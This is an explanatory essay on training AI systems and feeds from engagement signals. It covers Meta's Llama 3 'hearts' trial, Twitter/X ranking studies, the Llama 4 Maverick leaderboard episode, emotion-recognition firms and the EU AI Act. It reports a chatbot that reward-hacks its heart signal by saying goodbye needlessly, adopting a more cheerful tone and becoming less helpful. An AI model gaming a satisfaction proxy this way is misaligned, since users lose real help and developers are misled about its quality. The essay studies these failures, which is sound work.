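The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, using a million replies selected so that 10% had one. They then trained three versions of the large language model Llama 3 70B with rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7), safety (0.3) and hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version). The helpfulness and safety reward models had learned from the judgements of paid annotators. The researchers randomly assigned real users to one of the three versions and collected at least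 a million prompts for each.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one, while helpfulness fell. In their summary, Han and colleagues describe helpfulness and safety as maintained, which overstates how well the higher-weight version did. They put that version's loss of helpfulness at 16%, but the percentage has little meaning because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. The scores do show that answers were less helpful when hearts were given more weight.

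The version with the higher weight also learned to say goodbye for no reason. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. When one user typed gibberish, this version said goodbye, and it did so again each time the user typed more.

The goodbyes that attracted attention probably explain little of the increase in hearts. Per million replies, the version with the higher weight on hearts produced about 21,000 more replies containing "bye" than the version with no such weight. If each of these was twice as likely as usual to get a heart, together they would add about 21 hearts, out of a total gain of 280. Most of the gain must have come from something else, so removing the goodbyes would leave most of the effect of training in place. The researchers' main candidate for the other cause is a more cheerful tone,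 with more exclamation marks.

The trial also helps show where the failure occurred. The reward model's average score rose by about 18% and 33% for the two trained versions, which is within the margin of error of the real increases in hearts. The model therefore predicted hearts about as well as the trial could measure, but hearts became a worse measure of whether an answer was helpful. Predicting hearts more accurately would not fix this. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes gave lower scores to proper refusals, as one would expect if users do the same.

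One proposed remedy is to reward hearts only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores together. A charming but unhelpful answer would then get no reward for its hearts. The remedy depends on the model that scores helpfulness, which also has faults.

### What a live trial leaves out

Random assignment makes the Meta trial good evidence that training on hearts produces more hearts, but the trial is much weaker evidence about whether people were better off.

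Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were correlated with continued use. If a new user gave hearts to a share of replies ten percentage points higher on the first day, the user's odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up clicks, the figure was 5%. But people who like a chatbot are likely both to give hearts and to come back, so raising the number of hearts would not necessarily bring more users back. The trial could have tested this by comparing how many users of each version returned, but the paper does not report that comparison.

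Even if users returned, that would not prove the chatbot was helping them either. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night about a failing marriage may be getting help or putting off a decision, and would count as an active user in both cases. To tell the two apart, Meta would have to keep people on the same version for months and ask them about their lives.

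A smaller flaw is that the researchers treated every prompt as independent, even though one person can send dozens of prompts and give many hearts. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than they report. This casts little doubt on the 28% increase, but the reported range for the 9.7% increase is already 0.7% to 18.7%, so a proper calculation might not rule out zero.

Training on different signs of satisfaction can also have opposite effects on a chatbot's behavior. The versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end conversations. Training on time spent would probably have taught the chatbot to keep people talking.

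### Engagement and what people say they want

Social media companies have long used time spent and similar signals to rank posts. Their systems predict whether a user will like, repost, reply to or linger on a post, and show the posts with the highest predicted engagement. This is implicit feedback on a huge scale, because a user who lingers on a post has not said it was worth reading.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking system would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see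 tweets like it.

Users liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked the ranked political tweets less (by 0.18). The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Twitter's experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so for political tweets the engagement score rose while users' stated satisfaction fell.

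Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline for each user from the tweets that the user had said they wanted. It contained less anger and partisanship, but it mostly left out attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Asking people what they want can correct a system's mistakes about their preferences, but some people want to see their opponents insulted.

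Each user had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement system, so a real service based on stated wishes might look different. The study also captured only single moments, so it could not show whether months of angry tweets change anyone's views. A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility within three months.

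Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, offer a possible reason for the mismatch. They asked 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30), while posts the ranking system promoted tended to go against them (−0.15). This mismatch with users' values was larger for Democrats, and in a repeat of the study it disappeared for Republicans.

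Likes and reposts matched people's values well. Replies matched them much less, probably because people often reply to disagree. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement the researchers recorded, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every other kind of engagement counted as much as a like, replies would supply about two thirds of the total score, and people who argued with a post would be shown more posts like it.

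The researchers have not tested this explanation by experiment, and they recorded only 961 acts of engagement from 149 people. The explanation still illustrates a general risk of implicit feedback. Strong reactions are easy to detect, and a system that cannot distinguish anger from interest will reward both.

### Voting on chatbots

Public rankings of chatbots ask people directly which chatbot they prefer. On Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, visitors compare two chatbots without seeing their names. The site turns their votes into ratings using the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each chatbot's strength from which others it beats. A high ranking brings publicity, so developers have a reason to make chatbots that win votes.

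Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 and advertised its high place in this ranking, but people had voted on a different version, called "experimental". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version ranked second, and the public version came 32nd when the site tested it. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that Meta should have made clear that it had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

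Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions' answers to the same prompts. In more than nine out of ten cases, an AI judge found that the experimental version was wordier and more enthusiastic and used more bold text. These qualities tend to win votes. In Arena's own analysis, *Sentiment Control*, answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

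Meta may also have benefited from testing many models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private Meta models on the site in the month before the release. Developers could test such models and publish only the best result. If all 27 were equally good and random variation in votes gave each rating a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would still be about 20 points too high on average. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and had complained to the site about its treatment.

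Chatbot Arena has tried to correct its rankings for style. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry calculation, so that a model no longer gets credit for wins that these differences predict. Length had the largest effect. With this correction, the experimental version of Maverick fell from second place to fifth.

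It is unclear whether such a correction makes a ranking more accurate. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) applied a fuller version to 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works in the same way. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, which raises an even chance to 52.6%. Correcting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more, but the corrected ranking did not clearly agree better with independent tests of ability. A longer answer may win because it is thorough or only because it looks thorough, and the correction removes credit in both cases.

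Votes do contain information about quality. In Chatbot Arena data from 2024, Findeis and colleagues found that people favoured factually correct answers, though less strongly than well-formatted or long ones. In another dataset, experts rewarded length somewhat less than other people did. The Maverick case shows that a developer can still climb the ranking by using a style that voters like, and that a user who downloads the winning model may not even get that style.

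### Companies that read faces and voices

Commercial use of facial expressions is older than chatbots. Affectiva, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology spinoff that Rosalind Picard co-founded, used webcams to record viewers' faces as they watched commercials and sold the analysis to advertisers. This is one of the more defensible uses, because advertisers compare averages over many viewers and often want the reaction itself.

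In 2014, Teatreneu, a comedy theatre in Barcelona, charged spectators by the laugh. According to press reports, cameras on the seats counted each person's laughs, at €0.30 each up to a maximum of €24. Spectators could pay less by keeping a straight face, so the charge could make the count a less accurate measure of how funny they found the show.

*WIRED* reported in 2024 that Britain's Network Rail had tested cameras with Amazon's image-recognition software at several railway stations. The report drew on documents that the campaign group Big Brother Watch had obtained. The documents suggested using passengers' estimated emotions to measure satisfaction and to increase revenue from advertising and shops. The supplier said it had dropped the emotion analysis during the trial. Amazon's instructions for the software warn that it judges only how a face looks, not what the person feels, which rules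 out the use the documents proposed.

In June 2022, Microsoft announced that its Face service would no longer infer emotional states or report attributes such as age, gender and smiling. New customers lost access to these features at once, and existing customers a year later. The company cited the lack of scientific agreement on what "emotions" are, the difficulty of applying such inferences across uses, regions and groups of people, and privacy concerns. It kept the option of using the features in a few controlled cases, such as an app that describes the surroundings to blind people.

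These companies used expressions to measure people's responses. Hume AI, founded by the emotion researcher Alan Cowen, has come closest to proposing expressions as a way to train AI. When it launched a voice assistant in March 2024, Cowen criticised systems guided by "superficial human ratings" and described an alternative that learns from "proxies of human happiness". This closely resembles Bill Hibbard's 2001 plan. Hume's announcement included no trial of whether people whose voices the system rates as happier are better off, so it is evidence only of the company's aim.

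### What European law allows

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems that infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their faces and voices. Its preamble lists satisfaction and amusement among these emotions. Software meets the Act's definition of such a system if it treats a smile as a sign of satisfaction, but not if it only detects the smile. Software that looks for complaints in typed messages also falls outside the definition, because text is not biometric data.

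Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to infer people's emotions at work and in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The preamble justifies the ban partly by the imbalance of power in these places, and partly by "serious concerns" about the science, citing limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Psychologists have raised the same doubts about reading feelings from faces.

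The ban does not protect customers. Under the European Commission's guidelines from February 2025, for example, a call centre may use voice analysis to detect an angry customer but not to track the feelings of its own staff. A museum could likewise let a robot estimate how satisfied its visitors are, but not how its guides feel about their work.

Since 2 August 2026, anyone using an emotion recognition system in these permitted ways has had to tell the people exposed to it that it is in use, with an exception for some police uses. They must follow data protection law as well. The Act also classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings requirements for risk management, data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Those requirements were due to apply from the same date, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to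 postpone them to 2 December 2027.

The preamble's doubts about reading faces apply to customers as much as to employees. The law treats the two groups differently because customers can usually walk away, and because a wrong guess about a shopper tends to do less harm than one that affects someone's job. That reasoning is weaker if developers use the guesses to train a system that millions of people talk to, because small errors can then affect how it treats all of them.

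Because people must be told about a satisfaction estimator, developers also need to test it on people who know about it. Such people may exaggerate their expressions, as the museum visitors in Amsterdam did, or cover their faces.
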